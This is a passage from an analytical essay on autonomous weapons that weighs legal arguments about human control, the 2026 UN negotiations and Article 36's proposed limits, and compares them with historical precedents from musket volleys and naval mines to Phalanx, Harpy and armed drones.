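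Proportionality raises the same difficulty, since nobody can estimate the harm around a tank without knowing which tank it is and where it stands. Sari sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon could send information back to a person, which takes time. It could make the assessment itself, which hardly anyone thinks current systems can do. Or its designers could make it break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This would severely limit its usefulness, and civilian property is harder to avoid than civilians.

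Sari disagrees mainly with the ICRC, which holds that decisions about the lawfulness of an attack "cannot be delegated to machine processes" and that people must therefore make them before activation. Sari replies that if this were right, nobody could lawfully use an autonomous weapon, because part of the verification is always unfinished at launch. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most governments do not. Sari concludes that a machine may carry out any part of the verification that it can do to the standard the law sets for people. Since commanders must do everything feasible, they must still involve people who would verify more reliably than the machine, unless the military disadvantage of the delay would far outweigh the added protection.

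The ICRC has a better answer than he acknowledges. Suppose a commander has established that only the enemy column can reach a certain stretch of road in the next five minutes. The commander has then checked every tank the weapon could hit, without knowing which ones it will hit. Only a change during those five minutes, such as a surrender, could make the assessment wrong. This reasoning fails if the limits are a whole valley and an afternoon, because nobody can check everything that might enter. The disagreement therefore matters less as the limits tighten, and where they are loose, the legality of the attack depends heavily on how well the machine verifies targets.

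### Judging the attack instead of the weapon

Nathan Wood (2026) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that distinction governs attacks, not weapons. He is replying to the many critics who think autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. A bomb cannot tell them apart either, so the law places the duty to distinguish on whoever drops it. Wood thinks the right test is whether a person can direct a particular weapon at a military objective in a particular place and keep its effects within legal limits.

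Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, usually work there, and a few dozen more work in the office block next door. He assumes that the centre is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker could drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building. The alternative is a small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The attacker expects it to kill all the soldiers and three to five of the civilians.

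Wood rejects the objection that the drone aims at the cleaner, whereas the bomb kills her as a side effect. He argues that the commander has the same aim in both cases, to attack the command centre. In his view, the drone makes no choices but carries out a process that the commander started, much as a shell follows its trajectory. He thinks the duty to minimise harm may even oblige a commander to use the drone if it would kill fewer civilians.

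This reply depends on the drone not being an agent. If an officer sent in a soldier known to shoot cleaners, the officer could not call their deaths incidental, because the soldier would be choosing to attack them. It also helps that someone has selected the building as the target, whereas the two-hour weapon has no such building. If its commander describes the objective as "enemy tanks on this road", that is a class of target, but the law requires an attack to have a specific military objective. Wood's reasoning applies to the road only if the limits on the deployment are tight enough to make it an attack on the column rather than an open search.

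Wood is also more optimistic than most critics about surrender. The law protects enemies who clearly express an intention to surrender, but does not require attackers to guess at unexpressed intentions. Machines can recognise raised hands or discarded weapons, and South Korean sentry guns reportedly do so already. With wounded enemies, the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so it requires less of a pilot than of an infantryman clearing a trench. He does not think an army can escape its duties by fitting its weapons with poor sensors, since a weapon's shortcomings restrict where a commander may use it.

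### The proposed limits

Article 36 distinguishes weapons that apply force to a "where and when", as when a gunner chooses a place and a time, from weapons that apply it to a "what". Someone who activates a sensor-triggered weapon chooses a kind of target but does not know exactly where or when the explosion will happen. With the proposed limits, that person would know more about both.

A target profile can only approximate what its designers had in mind. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under more than ten kilograms of pressure, which could come from a soldier, a child or a cow. A weapon that responds to engine heat may strike a tank or a delivery lorry. The commander therefore needs to know everything that would match the profile, including things nobody wants to hit. Article 36 warns that testing such a weapon only on armoured vehicles may lead the commander to believe that it attacks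 nothing else.

For the same reason, the group suggests banning profiles that change during use, because the commander would have approved something different from what the weapon later did. It also worries about profiles produced by machine learning, since the features that cause a false match may not resemble anything a person would notice. A strict rule based on that concern would exclude much of modern image recognition.

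Some people propose a second kind of profile, for things the weapon must not strike, so that it would hold fire near an ambulance, for example. Article 36 is wary of this because the law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, while such a weapon would spare only those it recognised as protected. Commanders might also use it in places they would otherwise have avoided. The group suggests that they should assess the danger to civilians as though the safeguard did not exist. That seems sensible where the safeguard is unproven, but if tests show that it works well, ignoring it would make the assessment less accurate.

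A limit on area lets the commander find out who lives there, which vehicles use the roads and where the hospital is. The larger the area, the less anyone is likely to know about each part of it. The limit applies to where the weapon may strike, not how far it can travel. For example, a drone could fly fifty miles with its targeting switched off and then search a single bend in the road.

Limits on duration keep that knowledge current. The age of the information also matters, because a five-minute search offers little protection if the commander last checked the road yesterday. As Article 36 notes, the Red Cross told the UN group of experts in March 2019 that legal assessments must be "reasonably proximate in time" to the attack.

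A mistake becomes more likely as the number of strikes grows. If each strike independently has a 2 per cent chance of hitting the wrong thing, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 11 per cent with six strikes and 64 per cent with fifty. Mistakes may also cluster, because a weapon that mistakes one tractor for a tank will probably mistake the next one too. A commander who knows that the column has six tanks could cap the weapon at six strikes, which would limit the damage from a mistake. The force of each strike also matters, because a large warhead endangers people whose position the commander cannot know in advance. Article 36 proposes no maximum for either because it considers that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary.

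Keeping civilians out of the area removes much of the uncertainty. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already allows some landmines only inside a marked area with a fence or other barrier, monitored by soldiers. Article 36 suggests either a similar rule for any weapon whose target profile matches both civilian and military objects, or a ban on using it where the two are mixed. But fences decay, and the soldiers guarding them may have to flee. Armies may also come to treat staying away as the civilians' responsibility.

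Unlike the other limits, the ability to intervene lets the commander correct a forecast that turns out to be wrong. If the tank crews climb out with their hands up, a person with a working link, a view of the scene and enough time to act can stop the attack. A commander who expects jamming would have to set the other limits as though intervention were impossible.

These limits can partly substitute for one another. A weapon that searches empty desert might safely run for hours, while in a village even ten minutes could be too long. This is the main reason supporters resist fixed numbers, and it also makes their position hard to turn into a rule.

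### Strict control by default

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) that people should by default keep a high level of control over selecting and engaging targets. States could accept less control for particular weapons and uses, but only through an international agreement.

They argue that a person must fill three roles: preventing a malfunction from becoming a massacre, being answerable in criminal law if the attack is a crime, and ensuring that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives. The first role is still needed even when machines become more accurate on average, because machines make different mistakes from people. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which no soldier would do.

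For the second role, Amoroso and Tamburrini use an account of control from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur without that order. To know this, the commander must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one he or she has in mind. A newer version of the Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, during which the enemy could move a radar from empty ground to a site beside a school. If the weapon then struck the radar and killed children, the commander might lack the intent or knowledge needed for a conviction, and the engineers could say that nobody can test for every situation. This would create a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

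Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single rule for all weapons, whether permissive or strict. The Dutch government has advocated a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise enough control when they plan the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this may work for a mapped fuel depot but not for targets that appear unexpectedly. A rule against all autonomy would ban defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets and which few people consider objectionable. Human supervision may be enough for such defences, but it would give people little control over fast offensive weapons, which act before anyone can stop them.

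The default puts the burden of proof on those who want less control, which is reasonable while nobody can predict how these weapons will behave in a confused battle. The procedure for exceptions is less convincing. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014 and did not agree on what counts as one until September 2026. If every exception also needed consensus, a single state could keep a useful and fairly safe weapon off the list for years.

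### The UN talks of 2026

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, and in August 2026 it published a working paper on what the treaty should include (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people directly. It would restrict other autonomous weapons by type of target, area, duration and situation of use.

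Governments at the UN talks have taken a more flexible approach. Their draft of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The June 2026 draft changed the wording but kept the idea. According to Sari, it treats human judgement and control as necessary to uphold the law, but does not require constant direct control. The appropriate level depends on the circumstances and on what the weapon can do. The draft also provides that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

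All the delegations supported changing "may only be used" to "must only be used" in the sentence that requires compliance with the law of war. They broadly agreed that people have an essential role, but disagreed about how to describe it. Several objected that the phrase used for this role was vague, that governments understood it differently and that it did not clearly reflect existing law. In March the United States had resisted "human control", which many states want in a binding rule.

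Sari says the June draft can be read in two ways. It could let people and machines divide the work in any way that results in lawful attacks, or it could reserve certain tasks for people in all circumstances, as the ICRC wants. The draft calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which could mean that a person must make each legal assessment or only that a person is responsible for it. The ambiguity probably helped delegations to tolerate the text, but it doesn't tell a commander using a weapon that operates for two hours whether a person must make each assessment during that time.

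At the Convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, the member states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not commit to making it legally binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted that they had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. The decision keeps the talks going, and those who want firm limits could still obtain them, but governments that prefer voluntary guidance have not conceded anything.

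### Weapons aimed at people

*Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the Red Cross's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December, soon after the November conference, calls on governments to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, on the ground that machines should not decide who lives or dies. A separate ban now has one practical attraction, because it is much easier to say whether a weapon is built to attack people than whether a commander exercised an appropriate level of judgement.

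Article 36 argues for such a ban on moral and practical grounds. Its moral objection is that a weapon with a target profile for people reduces them to a pattern of sensor data and kills them for matching it, which the group considers dehumanising for soldiers as well as civilians. In practice, combatant status also changes with behaviour and circumstances. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders becomes *hors de combat*, but may look much the same to a sensor. Armies might also fall back on crude markers such as age and sex. The group points to reports that the United States counted "military-age" men killed by drones as combatants, and fears that someone could build the same assumption into a weapon.

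Article 36 suggests two weaker rules if governments will not accept a full ban. Armies could use such weapons only where they had effectively excluded civilians, and could not use profiles based on age, race, gender or other social identities.

The ban would still permit weapons that kill people. A weapon that destroys a tank will probably kill the crew, even though its target profile describes only the vehicle. Article 36 accepts this and objects to profiling people, not to every death that a sensor-triggered weapon causes. The practical argument supports that distinction fairly well, because a tank remains a military object whatever its crew are doing. The moral argument supports it less well, since a soldier inside a tank might find dying because the tank matched a pattern just as dehumanising as dying because he matched one.

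Wood's command centre example shows how a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. It would rule out the drone, which would kill three to five civilians, and leave the bomb, which would kill all the civilians inside. Supporters of a ban could reply that he has chosen the numbers, and that armies with cheap weapons for hunting people would not use them only on buildings they would otherwise have bombed. That reply depends on a prediction about how armies would behave, which a government confident in its own restraint is unlikely to accept.

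### Too loose or too restrictive

Those who think a person must judge each killing will find this position too permissive. The commander may know that only the column can reach the road, but does not decide that a particular crew should die. Tight limits reduce mistakes, but they do not require anyone to make that decision. Leveringhaus would object more narrowly that there may be nobody present to show mercy. A short deployment and a working link to an operator would partly meet that objection.

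The legal version also risks being circular. Article 36 suggests limiting area and duration so that commanders can fulfil their legal obligations, but those obligations do not define how large an area is too large. "Context-appropriate" is as open to broad interpretation as the American "appropriate". Sari, who supports a flexible standard, thinks it will remain "an empty shell" until governments specify which tasks machines may perform and under what conditions. Requiring commanders to record before launch what they expect the weapon to encounter would make the standard firmer. Investigators could then compare the record with what happened, and a commander who had no specific expectations would have difficulty claiming to have judged the attack.

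Other critics find the limits too restrictive. An army that must limit how long and how widely its weapons operate may lose tanks and soldiers to an enemy without such limits. Jamming can cut a weapon's link to its operator when a long search would be most useful, and a moving target may escape before a person can verify it. Some governments at the UN talks also fear that broad rules would cover weapons they already use lawfully.

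The limits do have military drawbacks, but that does not show they are wrong. The rules on proportionality and precautions also make armies forgo opportunities, and they bind an army even when its enemy ignores them. The objection about existing weapons is harder to dismiss. Naval mines and some anti-tank munitions already strike whatever matches a simple sensor pattern, and gunners often fire at places they cannot see. Defenders of the limits have to say whether these weapons and practices meet them, and whether armies should give up any that do not.

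## How earlier weapons changed who decides

People who are untroubled by autonomous weapons often point out that militaries already have them. About forty militaries have deployed such weapons since the early 1980s, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, including guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Robert Work, US Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014 to 2017, begins his account in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) with a 1943 torpedo that steered towards the noise of a submarine. He concludes that American forces long ago "gave weapons their proxy to select and engage targets". If he is right, the commander who releases the two-hour weapon is doing what sailors and gunners have done for generations.

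The claim treats several different changes as one. In most of Work's examples of this proxy, a person had already chosen a target or group of targets, and the weapon only had to find it. A new weapon can move the person who chooses farther from the target, make that person choose earlier, or pass the choice to someone of a different rank. It can also replace the choice of a particular target with the choice of a kind of target, as happens under deployment authorisation. An army that accepted one of these changes did not necessarily accept the others.

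### Volleys on command

A soldier firing alone picks his own target. In the eighteenth century, European infantry mostly fired together, standing shoulder to shoulder, and an officer chose which enemy formation to fire at and when. A volley might come from a platoon of twenty-five men or from a battalion of nearly a thousand. Selesky, in *Muskets and Musketry*, compares a volley's effect at fifty yards to a shotgun's, and notes that aiming at individual men was not a significant part of these tactics. After the first volley, smoke might hide the enemy completely.

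Hagist (2013), in *The Aim of British Soldiers*, shows that British instructors taught recruits to aim by looking along the barrel and had them practise at targets. In Boston early in 1775, one regiment fired from a wharf at life-sized wooden figures of men floating in the harbour. But even a soldier who aimed carefully at the opposing line had little control over which enemy he hit.

Nobody selected the particular men who died, but an officer selected the group to fire at. He did so a few seconds beforehand, usually with the group in plain view, and could still change his mind. Weapons and Warfare, a military-history website, quotes General Burgoyne reminding his troops after a battle in 1777 of the rule "never to fire but by order of an officer". It also describes a company under heavy fire in St Lucia that had already levelled its muskets when Major George Harris called out that his orders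 were not to fire. The men lowered their muskets without firing.

A volley therefore resembles an attack on an armoured column that a commander has approved as a group. It is a precedent for letting chance decide which members of a chosen group are hit, but a poor precedent for sending a weapon to search for a group.

Some officers at the time thought it worse to single a man out. In 1776 the American scout Benjamin Whitcomb shot the British general Patrick Gordon outside battle. The British commander offered fifty guineas for Whitcomb, alive or dead, and one officer called the killing murder, according to Journal of the American Revolution's *Infamous Skulkers* (2013). The British also thought it uncivilised, or at least unsporting, that American sharpshooters often picked off officers, according to HistoryNet. Lussu felt much the same about shooting the Austrian with the cigarette. Officers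 had a selfish reason to object, since marksmen singled them out. Still, these reactions count against the idea that soldiers have always regarded a decision about each particular enemy as a mark of respect.

### Targets the gunner cannot see

Until the late nineteenth century, most gunners fired at things they could see. Longer-ranged rifles and faster-firing guns then made it deadly to stand in the open, so armies moved their artillery behind hills. The gun's commander had previously seen the target, chosen it and given the order to fire, but with the gun behind a hill, somebody else had to see the target.

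Between the world wars the US Army adopted its present division of artillery work among a forward observer, a fire-direction centre and the crews on the gun line. The observer, often a junior officer, sees the target but cannot fire at it. The staff of the fire-direction centre, who see only a map, calculate settings for the guns. They also decide which guns will fire and how many shells to use, and may give another request priority.

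The delay between choosing a target and striking it grew to a few minutes. In that time a truck could drive off or a bus could arrive, though an observer who was still watching could call for the guns to stop. Distance alone did not stop people from choosing particular targets, because a person still looked at the target and asked for fire on it.

Armies also fired artillery without an observer. In "harassing and interdiction" fire, staff picked a crossroads or trail from a map and had the guns shell it at intervals, often at night, in case the enemy was using it. They planned this perhaps hours ahead, and the shells hit whoever was there. Of all artillery practices, this one comes closest to an autonomous weapon in how little the person ordering the fire knows about who will be hit. It may be less selective than a good autonomous weapon, because the shells land whether or not anybody is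 there.

A pilot attacking a train sees it and chooses to attack it. Area bombing took that choice much further from the people releasing the weapons. In February 1942 the British Air Staff directed Bomber Command to concentrate on attacking the morale of German civilians, above all industrial workers. Its commander, Arthur Harris, normally chose a city in the morning for that night's raid, using maps, photographs and weather forecasts. The crews arrived in the dark and generally aimed at coloured flares that other aircraft had dropped.

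Inaccurate bombing made large targets attractive. According to Work, half of all American bombs dropped over Germany fell within 3,300 feet of their targets, a circle about a mile and a quarter across. American commanders sent formations of up to a thousand bombers to improve the chance that some bombs would hit the intended target. Work describes harm to civilians as an "expected and accepted fact of warfare".

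In 1977, more than thirty years after the raids, states responded to this kind of bombing with a rule in Additional Protocol I against treating separate military objectives in a town as one target. People had selected each of those cities by name, usually within a day of the attack, but had not tried to separate the factories from the streets around them. Human selection at a high level therefore does not guarantee restraint.

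### Mines and the people who set them off

A naval captain who stops a steamer can read its name and flag before deciding whether to fire. An officer who lays a contact mine does not know which ship will set it off, or whether that will happen within the hour or after the war. The officer has chosen a place and a trigger, and the trigger is crude because any ship's hull can set it off.

Both sides laid many mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Governments then wanted rules to protect neutral trade and to uphold the immunity of enemy merchant ships from attack without warning, as the introduction to lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VIII) on Submarine Mines, 1907* explains. The convention, whose text the US State Department's Office of the Historian reproduces, left the weapon in use and restricted it in these ways:

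- A mine without an anchor has to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.
- An anchored mine has to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo as soon as it misses.
- Nobody may lay mines off an enemy's coast and ports with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping.
- States that stop watching a minefield have to warn shipowners of the danger as soon as military needs permit, and states have to do their utmost to clear their mines after the war.

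These limits on time and place resemble those that the Red Cross and Article 36 now propose for autonomous weapons. The one-hour rule ties how long a weapon stays active to a person's control over it. But navies could get round several of the limits. A government could nearly always name some purpose besides intercepting commercial shipping, and states without suitable mines had only to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". The convention also applied only in wars where every party had joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal article on the treaty, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since, and that it leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without being struck. The convention still helped shape the customary law that binds navies today.

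According to the preamble, "the existing position of affairs makes it impossible to forbid" naval mines, so governments would restrict them until better rules could be found. The drafters did not claim that mines were acceptable in themselves, which weakens the case for citing the naval mine as a weapon that states have considered and approved.

Later mines could be much more selective. CAPTOR, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, was a torpedo in a capsule anchored in deep water. Its sonar responded only to submarines, not surface ships. If it detected a hostile submarine in wartime, it would release the torpedo without human supervision. Work considers the risk of a mistake extremely low, because there were no civilian objects that far down, the mine reacted only to a particular kind of sound, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were and keep away. Like the commander of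 the two-hour weapon, the officer who laid the mine chose a class of target, but in a place where little else could match the target profile.

A soldier who ambushes a path with a rifle sees who is coming, but one who buries a land mine there leaves it to explode under whoever steps on it. Some mines still in the ground date from the world wars, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026), so a mine can explode after the person who chose to lay it has died.

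Governments adopted the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, often called the Ottawa Convention, in 1997, and it came into force in 1999. Its preamble, in UNMAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, gives humanitarian reasons for the ban. Mines were killing or maiming hundreds of people a week, mostly civilians and especially children, and they kept refugees from going home and held back economies for years. *Are landmines illegal*, from the Swiss demining organisation FSD, lists a mine's inability to distinguish a soldier from a civilian among the main reasons for the ban.

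The Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A directional mine that a watching soldier sets off by wire may throw the same steel fragments at the same path, but it falls outside the definition because the soldier, not the victim, triggers it. Of these precedents, this distinction comes closest to the demand for a human decision about each killing. But the treaty does not state such a principle, and concern for civilians is enough to explain the distinction, because a watching soldier can let a child walk past.

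The ban also does not cover mines meant for vehicles, even those fitted with devices that explode when somebody tampers with them. Most people on foot are too light to set off a mine with a heavy trigger, but a bus can still detonate one. At the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for an exemption for Korea and for a definition that would allow some of its anti-tank weapons containing anti-personnel mines. The other governments overwhelmingly rejected its attempts to amend the text, according to the Arms Control Association, and the United States did not join the treaty.

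The ban now binds 162 countries, but Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have withdrawn, citing their security, and Ukraine has suspended the treaty, which its terms do not allow. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84 per cent of them civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The governments that withdrew did so because they have come to fear Russia more than the mines, not because the mines have improved.

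### From homing to searching

A submarine captain firing an ordinary torpedo calculated where one ship would be and aimed at that point. Homing torpedoes corrected for the captain's errors. The American Mk-24, known as Fido, entered combat in May 1943. An aircraft dropped it near a German submarine, and hydrophones around its middle picked up the submarine's noise and guided the torpedo towards it. The airmen chose the submarine, typically after catching it on the surface or seeing it dive, and the torpedo needed only minutes to find it.

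Germany's Wren torpedoes, which CNAS (2018) counts among the ancestors of today's homing missiles, steered toward propeller noise. The captain still chose a particular ship, often a convoy escort, but the torpedo might head for a louder vessel instead. German crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after firing in case the torpedo turned toward them. The captain's choice was therefore less binding than it had been with a torpedo that ran straight.

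Lipton (2023) notes in The New York Times that homing munitions generally cannot be recalled after launch, and quotes the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre comparing one to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect". A person still chooses the target. The CBU-105 bomb, which the United States used in Iraq in 2003, leaves slightly more of that choice to the weapon. A planner picks a concentration of armoured vehicles, and the bomb scatters forty small submunitions over an area of up to 1,500 by 500 feet. Each one selects a vehicle by laser and infrared sensor. The Pentagon regards this as semi-autonomous because a person selected the group.

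The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, fielded in the early 1980s, was close to the border between weapons whose targets are chosen by people and weapons that select their own. A captain with a gun or a short-range missile could usually see the enemy ship or follow it on radar. With the Tomahawk, the captain fired along a bearing towards a ship at an estimated distance over the horizon. If the missile found nothing when it arrived, it began a radar search of the area the ship could have reached in the meantime.

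That area grows with the square of the delay. In half an hour, a ship travelling at thirty knots can reach any point within fifteen nautical miles, a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. In an hour, the circle is four times as large. The captain has a particular ship in mind, but the longer the delay, the less certain it is that the missile will find that ship rather than another. A longer delay can therefore change the target from a particular ship to a class of targets without anybody deciding that it should. The US Navy never used the missile in combat and has retired it, so there is no combat record from which to estimate how often it would have hit a tanker.

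Suppressing an air-defence radar used to mean finding that radar and sending an aircraft or missile against it. Israel's Harpy searches for its own target. The person who launches it chooses an area and a class of target, defined by a library of hostile radar signals, and may not know of any particular radar there. C4ISRNET's *Five questions on autonomous weapons and the future of war* puts the Harpy's search time at about two and a half hours, compared with perhaps ninety minutes between decision and impact for a cruise missile that does not search. Israel has sold the Harpy to several countries, and it is probably the best evidence that searching weapons are already in service. Its targets are unusually easy to recognise, however, because few civilians operate anything that transmits like an air-defence radar.

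After the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraqi crews drove mobile missile launchers out of hiding, fired and drove off again, American engineers developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS. It could fly up to seventy miles, search sixty-two square miles, and destroy any vehicle that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of striking the wrong thing was too high, especially over a larger area or a longer search. A radio link would have let a person check the target, but it would have made the weapon more expensive and given the enemy something to attack.

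### Automatic defences

Kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 persuaded the US Navy that people plotting aircraft by hand could not keep up with a mass attack. The first computers only helped people do this work. In the late 1950s, the SAGE network combined radar reports from around the United States and showed operators which defences were in range, but the operators still gave the orders. Later versions could send updates directly to the units that would fire.

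By the 1980s some weapons could detect, track and fire at targets on their own. The Phalanx is a radar-guided Gatling gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles, and an operator facing too many of them can switch it to automatic. The Aegis system on American warships and the Army's Patriot missile batteries also have automatic modes. Steele and Heinze write in *From Smart to Autonomous Weapons* that in ordinary use Aegis identifies a likely enemy and presents it to an operator, who decides whether to fire.

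Before these systems, a gunner watched an aircraft come in and chose to shoot at it. In automatic mode, the crew chooses when to hand over control and what counts as a threat, then watches symbols on a screen. The crew may make these choices seconds or hours before the first shot. A missile flying just under the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three seconds, so a supervisor may have almost no time to stop a mistake.

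Few governments object to automatic systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. A missile has nobody inside, cannot surrender and is hard to mistake for anything else. The crew is present and can take back control when friendly aircraft are nearby. Several of these reasons do not apply when the target is an aeroplane. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner, although in that case a person had given the order. None of the reasons applies when the target is on a road in another country.

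### Choices that came back to people

Guided weapons gave people back some of the choice over targets that earlier weapons had taken away, so autonomous weapons are not the next step in an unbroken loss of human choice. According to Work, guided weapons miss by an average of tens of feet or less, whatever the range. An air staff that once had to settle for a district can now choose one building and reject the one next door. Aircrews may see no more than crews did in the Second World War, and in Kosovo they often saw less, but someone has chosen the specific building to be hit. In 1943 that choice would have been of no use, because bombing was too inaccurate to carry it out.

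In the mid-twentieth century the political scientist Hans Morgenthau described "push-button war", in which people kill enemies they never see. The pilot of an armed drone may be several thousand miles from the target, yet Steele and Heinze observe that no pilot has had so close a view of it. They compare the pilot to the soldiers in Walzer's stories who could not bring themselves to shoot a naked man, and they cite evidence that some drone crews suffer as much combat stress as pilots on the battlefield. The crew can watch a house for days. A laser-guided missile takes less than a minute to arrive from a typical range, and the crew can still steer it into an empty field if a child walks into view. In Ukraine, too, many pilots of small drones watch a single vehicle or soldier until impact.

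The choice of target also moved up the ranks. A fighter pilot who spots an armed man on the ground usually has to decide alone or with a controller on the radio. A drone can stay overhead for a day and send its pictures to a headquarters, where a senior officer can study them and ask a lawyer. Some politicians and staffs were choosing individuals as targets seventy years after their predecessors had chosen cities in 1942. Under rules that President Obama approved in 2013 for strikes outside active war zones, officials and lawyers from several departments reviewed proposals to kill a named person, and the president made the decision when they disagreed.

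This did not always make the decision clearer. Steele and Heinze quote the journalist Jane Mayer's report that the White House had delegated "trigger authority" to CIA officials, and that a computer algorithm weighed the likely harm to a nearby school or mosque before a strike. They worry that with so many people and programs involved, no one person holds the intention behind a strike. A pilot who is second-guessed may also come to feel that the judgement is made elsewhere. But the reviewers were considering a particular person, unlike a commander who launches the two-hour weapon.

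### Four changes, compared

Comparing the person's last choice in each case shows that the four changes are largely independent. The times are approximate and do not account for warnings or orders to stop.

| Weapon | Who chooses | What they choose | What they see | Time before the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musket volley | Officer in the line | An enemy formation | The formation, if the smoke allows | Seconds |
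| Observed artillery | Observer and fire-direction centre | A particular target | The target; a map | Minutes |
| Area bombing | Air commander and staff | A city | Maps and photographs | Half a day or more |
| Contact or land mine | Whoever lays it | A place and a trigger | Empty water or ground | Minutes to decades |
| Homing torpedo | Aircrew or captain | A particular vessel | The vessel, or signs of it | Minutes |
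| Phalanx on automatic | Ship's crew | A class of threats | Symbols on a screen | Seconds to hours |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | Ship's captain | A ship at an estimated position | A bearing and a distance | Tens of minutes |
| Harpy | Whoever launches it | An area and a class of radar | Often only a map | Up to a few hours |
| Armed drone | Crew, often with senior approval | A particular person, vehicle or building | Live video | Seconds to minutes |

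Distance is a poor guide to how well the person making the decision can see the target. Drone crews are the farthest away of anyone discussed here but have one of the best views, while a soldier burying a mine is within reach of the spot where the victim will stand but cannot see who that will be. The decision has moved both up and down the ranks. Air staffs took the choice of target away from pilots, while with a loitering weapon part of that choice falls to whoever sets the search area, who may be quite junior. Higher-ranking officers have legal advice and a wider picture of the war, but seldom a better view of the target.

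Time matters more, because facts go out of date. Yet a long delay does little harm when the target cannot move or change its use, as with a bridge chosen a week in advance. Delay does the most damage when the commander has chosen a class of targets rather than a particular one, because nobody then knows which facts need checking again. The Tomahawk's search area, the one-hour rule for drifting mines and the limits on LOCAAS all concern this problem, though they come from different decades.

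Only mines, automatic defences and weapons that search for targets clearly shift the human decision from a particular target to a class of targets. The Tomahawk makes this shift when it begins its search. Artillery, bombers and cruise missiles mostly add distance and delay between the decision and the strike, so they are weak evidence that machines have always selected targets.

### What the precedents are worth

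The claim that nothing is new is still partly true, because navies have for well over a century used weapons that strike ships no person picked out. Anyone who accepts Asaro's argument must already condemn mines, and would also have reason to object to a Phalanx that fires at a piloted aircraft. The Hague convention also shows that governments can regulate weapons whose victims nobody selects by placing duties on the states that use them, though none of its articles settles who is responsible when a mine sinks the wrong ship.

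Whether these earlier weapons justify delegating more decisions to machines depends on why people tolerated each one. People accepted automatic defences because attacks came too fast for a person to respond and the targets were mostly missiles. CAPTOR would have operated where there were no civilians, and the Harpy looks for a signal that civilians rarely send. Contact mines remained legal, with restrictions, because the naval powers would not give them up, and most states banned anti-personnel mines because they killed civilians. A weapon that searches a road for tanks could share some of the good reasons for accepting earlier weapons if the road is empty and the search is short, but belonging to the same category is not enough.

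Wide acceptance of a practice would not show that it was right, even if the cases matched exactly. Governments accepted the bombing of cities during the Second World War and later agreed to forbid it, though the people bombed during the war were just as innocent. Most armies used anti-personnel mines for decades before most governments called them intolerable. Sniping, by contrast, was once considered murder and is now an ordinary military speciality. Since these earlier and later judgements contradict each other, acceptance at a given date cannot settle whether a practice is right. Acceptance also tends to reflect the views of the governments that own a weapon, and the merchant sailors whose ships struck drifting mines had little say in the 1907 rules on naval mines.

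Acceptance of a practice is some evidence in its favour when people have watched it closely for a long time and had the chance to object. Ships have carried the Phalanx for decades, so we can learn something from its acceptance about automatic defence at sea, but little about weapons that search for targets on land, which have a much shorter history of use. The nearest American precedent for the two-hour weapon is LOCAAS, which the Pentagon decided not to field because its leaders doubted that the weapon would choose correctly among vehicles. They did not object to a machine making that choice, and they might have approved a more accurate weapon.

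## Whether it matters that the authoriser does not know the target

Even if a weapon were accurate enough to overcome the Pentagon's doubts about LOCAAS, the person who released it would still not know which tank it would destroy. Many opponents of autonomous weapons think this ignorance makes the decision to release it defective, however well the attack turns out. Testing that claim requires comparing attacks that turn out equally well and differ only in what the person who authorised them knew, intended or could still change.

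### Choosing a target and describing one

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) gives the standard statement of the difference. Someone using an ordinary weapon chooses a specific armoured vehicle at a particular street corner at that moment, whereas someone activating an autonomous weapon supplies a technical description of armoured vehicles, an area of so many square kilometres and a period of minutes or hours. The ICRC says it can therefore be argued that "the user is not applying their intent to each specific attack". A death may have a causal explanation, because the soldiers matched the target signature, but perhaps no one had a reason to attack those soldiers in those circumstances.

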